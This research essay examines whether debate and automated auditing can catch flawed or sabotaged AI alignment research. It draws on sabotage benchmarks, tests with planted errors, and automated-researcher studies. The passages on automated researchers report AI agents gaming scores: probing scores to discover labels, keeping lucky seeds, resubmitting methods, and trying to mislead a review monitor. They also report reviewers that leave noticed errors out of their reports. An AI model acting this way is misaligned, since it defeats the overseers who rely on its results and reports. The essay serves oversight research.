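*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, divides alignment work differently. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments. Conceptual research involves working out what developers should aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work involves making a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

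Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though it is often the hardest part of empirical research. Chen and colleagues' agents improved scores on existing benchmarks, so somebody else had already done the conceptual part. Cotton-Barratt also warns that people may be better at designing training that makes models aligned than at measuring whether it has worked. If so, optimising for the best available measures could produce a less aligned model than following their best guess about how to train it.

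Debate can serve two of these purposes. Training a model with debate is direct alignment work, which can succeed even if nobody combines the published evidence correctly. The Google DeepMind experiment on reward hacking is an example. Using debate to vet a safety assessment supports conceptual research, and the objections about correlated evidence apply fully to that use.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the main reason to automate empirical and direct work is to keep systems safe enough to avoid catastrophe until better conceptual research is available. That is a lower standard than solving alignment, but he expects it will be hard to be very confident that it has been met. Methods that worked on one generation of AI may not work on the next.

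### Human-led research has many of the same faults

People can make all the errors described above without AI. Five human teams could easily base their studies on the same flawed measure, and a human committee could treat the results as independent. According to a comment on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, people also find it difficult to do alignment research without a measurable goal. Bowkis and colleagues agree that assessments written by people contain systematic errors.

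This weakens their argument as a reason to reject debate. If a developer is going to use AI-written research anyway, the alternative to debate may be a lone judge reading the same papers. Adding an opponent who sometimes notices a shared assumption and doesn't often mislead the judge would be an improvement. But the argument is still a good reason not to let debate replace human research, because AI errors may be harder to find than human ones.

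Relying on people alone is also risky. Carlsmith fears that AI systems will greatly speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on a small number of slow human experts. Unless developers hold back capabilities development, those experts may not have enough time to finish the work.

It is unclear which kind of research programme would leave more errors undetected. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest giving agents the records of finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, so that researchers can compare the agents' conclusions with the known results.

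## Tests of debate on research work

Most experiments on debate have used stories, trivia, mathematics or puzzles. A developer planning to use debate on alignment research needs to know whether judges are better at finding flawed research with debate than alone. Only one direct test of this seems to have appeared by late 2026, and it found little or no benefit.

### A benchmark of altered research code

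Auditing Sabotage Bench, released in April 2026, measures how well an auditor can tell sound research from sabotaged research. It is built from nine existing AI safety papers. The auditor sees either the real programs and files behind a paper's experiments or a subtly altered version that would mislead anyone who relied on the results. Yudelson and colleagues, who ran the debate test, say people do quite poorly at telling the two apart.

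The test's main measure is AUROC, the chance that an auditor rates a randomly chosen altered codebase as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

An auditor with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms if sabotage is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 codebases are altered, and an auditor flags 80% of the altered ones and 20% of the others. It flags 206 codebases, but only eight of them are altered. Somebody has to sort through the other 198, so an audit method also needs a way to dismiss false accusations with little work.

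### The November 2026 test

Yudelson and colleagues tested whether debate would help a language model judge these codebases more accurately. They published their first results in November 2026 as a note on ongoing work in the SPAR research programme. Debate gave little or no improvement over a lone judge. They also split the audit among many parallel agents, each investigating one specific way the research might have been sabotaged. This raised AUROC by about 0.09, which was within noise.

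A gain of 0.09 would be useful if real, because the auditor would order nine more pairs out of every 100 correctly. But nine projects are very few. If each supplied one altered and one unaltered codebase, and the lone judge scored 0.75, the standard error of that score (the typical size of its chance error) would be about 0.12. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 0.75 to 0.84, researchers would need about 190 altered and 190 unaltered codebases for each method, or fewer if both methods were tested on the same ones. Making more alterations to the same nine projects would help less than adding new projects, because an auditor who understands a project has an advantage on every version of it.

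The same noise affects the result for debate. The test gives no reason to expect a large benefit, but it could have missed a gain or loss of 0.05 or 0.1.

The debaters also hadn't been trained to explain a flaw to a weaker judge. Elasky and Nakasako got mostly negative results with untrained debaters on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy, the single-adviser format, in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers did at least as well as judges who read a debate or a consultancy. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and more so when they read the transcripts. Choosing the best of four versions of each speech helped debate more than consultancy on one set of visual puzzles, so Elasky and Nakasako suggest that training might change these results, though they call this speculative.

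How much debate helps also depends on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat the alternatives once the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. Carro and colleagues tested both AI and human judges and found that the AI judges generally gained less from debate. The sabotage test used AI judges, so it doesn't show whether a competent safety researcher would have gained more.

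The test gives developers little reason to expect that an AI auditor will improve much just from having two existing models argue in front of it. It does not show whether trained debaters would help, or whether debate would help a human auditor.

### Why narrow investigations might work better

Finding an alteration in a large codebase is mainly a search problem. If Bob has not found the alteration, he has nothing specific to show the judge, and arguing longer with Alice won't help him find it. If the judge can read the same files as the debaters, debate also loses the advantage it had in the experiments where the stories were hidden from the judge. Giving each agent one place to look uses the extra computing for the search.

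*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides related evidence from how models summarise other people's research. It asked models about 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models also overstated what related papers had established, yet recognised most of these overstatements when they checked each paper's full text separately. Building the answer from the model's judgement and these separate checks raised Astra's rate of plain statements to 95%. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between what they judged and what they reported.

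An auditor that writes one overall report may also leave out errors it has noticed. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI peer reviewers and found that the system had noted some of the missed errors in its log but left them out of the final review. A narrow question makes such an omission harder, because the auditor has to answer yes or no about one possible flaw.

Using many investigators also produces many false alarms. If 40 agents each have an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a problem in a sound codebase, at least one will do so 55% of the time. Debate might be more useful after an agent reports a problem than at the start. Once an agent has reported that a particular line of code changes the result, Alice can defend the line and Bob can attack it, and the judge has something specific to examine. Comparing narrow investigations followed by debate with narrow investigations alone would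 show whether debate adds anything.

### Critics of papers and proofs

Other researchers have planted errors in papers and measured how many of the errors AI reviewers find. These experiments test whether Bob could find a flaw, which he must be able to do for debate's rules to matter.

*ProReviewer* used 115 papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, mentioned the error in 27% of cases. A model with 397 billion parameters, following the review procedure of AI-Scientist-v2, mentioned it in 21%. The larger model caught about a quarter of the errors in results and conclusions but only 9% of those in findings, while the 8-billion-parameter model caught 24–29% of each type.

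If Bob finds only 27% of flaws, he can't expose many more than that unless he also wins by bluffing. The judge would then have to uphold more than 73% of Alice's true claims to meet the earlier condition for honesty to be her better strategy. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably find more errors than these systems did, but a developer would need to measure this on its own kind of research.

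Results also depend on what a reviewer can check. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They measured how often twelve systems detected each type and severity of error, and how often each system raised false alarms on clean copies. Their own system looks up cited papers, checks mathematics with algebra software and runs code to test numerical claims. It was better than the others at finding citation errors in astrophysics, but in machine learning it did no better than the best single model, apparently because models can already recall that literature well without looking it up.

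Planted errors can be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types. Models found the first set so easily that the test was useless, and making it harder required deleting key clauses as well as inserting mistakes. An auditor of alignment research needs to catch similar omissions, such as Alice's silence about the general textbooks.

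The models differed surprisingly in which errors they caught in the psychology papers. This supports building Bob from a different model than Alice, or using several kinds of investigator. But the test did not measure false alarms, so it can't show how much wrong criticism a judge would have to read to get the benefit of using different models.

*Tampered ML* (2026) is closer to research judgement because it uses experiment proposals. Each item contains a research context, an original proposal, an altered version and a description of the flaw. Checking a proposal takes less work than auditing a finished paper, and a proposal has no results yet that could reveal the flaw.

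In mathematics, a critic can often point to an error that is much easier to check than the whole solution. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) relies on this in a test of eight models across 44 areas of mathematics. One model answers a question and another looks for errors, and they can then argue for up to five turns each. If other models agree that even one important error is real, the critic wins. This kind of debate suits objections that point to something specific, such as a counterexample, an invalid step or a line of code that changes the wrong variable. Bob can't point to anything so specific when he objects that a test on a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

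### Research that a benchmark can score

Some alignment research doesn't need a debate because its success can be measured with a score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and the measure, and gave each agent a general direction.

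The measure was the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% without those answers recovers half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

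The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, they found that the most common answer was often right. On programming questions, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually correct.
- They tried many random starting points for training and kept the luckiest.
- They changed single answers and watched the score to discover the correct labels.
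- They ran programs to see whether they worked, although the point was to learn from the weak model's supervision.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they fixed the test environment. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also scored well on the harder questions kept as a separate test, so the researchers recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets. One of the best methods worked on both the mathematics and the programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers adapted a top method to Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which is within noise. They suspect they used the production model poorly.

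In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the approach to ten measurable alignment failures. Claude Opus 4.8 agents surveyed earlier work and proposed training methods. They trained each model for about 30 minutes and used the scores to choose what to try next. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model closed 65% of the gap in an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model, but the audit covered only the same ten failures.

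These researchers took more precautions against gaming. The agents never saw the test examples, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. The monitor was a single judge answering a narrow question, much like the investigators in the sabotage test.

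A later review flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten it imitated the benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent could cheat in worse ways.

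They limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and leave out hard-to-supervise work such as designing oversight methods or getting a model to reveal what it knows. The agents also have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work that the success of alignment research is extremely difficult to measure.

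Debate would add little to deciding which of two methods scored higher, but it might help people judge whether the score means what they think it means. For example, a critic could have pointed out the line of code that ran the programs, and a judge could have checked it in minutes. Nobody has yet tested whether debate helps people judge conceptual claims, such as the claim that fewer deceptive answers on a benchmark imply less deception in use.

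### The experiment that is missing

A better test would first train debaters on research reports, using projects and types of flaw that do not appear in the final test. The debaters should be free to concede. Carro and colleagues forbade concessions in their prompts, which makes sense when each debater has an assigned answer, but if Bob may not concede, he has to invent a flaw when the research is sound.

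The test would need several kinds of flaw, including some that nobody planted. The unlearning report could contain all of these:

| Flaw | Example | How researchers learn the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Altered procedure | The grader counts refusals as ignorance | They made the change |
| Omission | The report does not say that restoration attempts used only general textbooks | They deleted the sentence |
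| Overstated conclusion | A result from a small model is assumed to hold for a large one | Somebody later tests the large model |
| Shared assumption | All ten evaluations assume that a model will show what it knows | A later method reveals knowledge that all ten missed |

The last two are the most important for a safety assessment and the hardest to collect. *Tampered ML* describes a benchmark called SPOT, which uses real errors from papers that were later corrected or retracted. SPOT therefore avoids invented flaws, but it includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which failures will appear in the next generation of AI, using only what people knew about the previous one. Debaters could argue over the same forecasts while the judge sees only the earlier evidence. The debaters' training data would have to end before the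 answers became public, because otherwise the debaters might remember the answers.

In a fair comparison, the lone judge has the same computing budget as the debate and can use it for narrow investigations or repeated checks. *VeRA* (2026) compares a single AI judge with a panel of five agents that debate for up to five rounds, all using the same model. The panel can contribute up to 25 times before a verdict, and a single judge might also do better with 25 attempts than with one. A human judge working without debate should have as many hours as one working with it, and an AI assistant with the same computing budget as the debate.

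*VeRA* also counts a mathematics problem as fully classified only if the system accepts the correct answer and rejects all the wrong ones. This rule would be useful for research because a judge that had to accept the sound report and reject every flawed version of it could not do well just by being suspicious. Researchers would still need to publish false alarms and missed flaws separately for each type of flaw, because a large gain on altered code could hide a loss on overstated conclusions.

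Such an experiment is affordable for the planted flaws. Comparing debate with a lone judge would take 3,040 hours of judging, if each method were tested on 190 flawed and 190 sound reports at four hours per report. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that is $456,000 for one type of flaw, and less if both methods used the same reports. For conceptual claims, the main constraint is time, since researchers would have to record the debates and verdicts now and wait, perhaps for years, to learn which claims were right.
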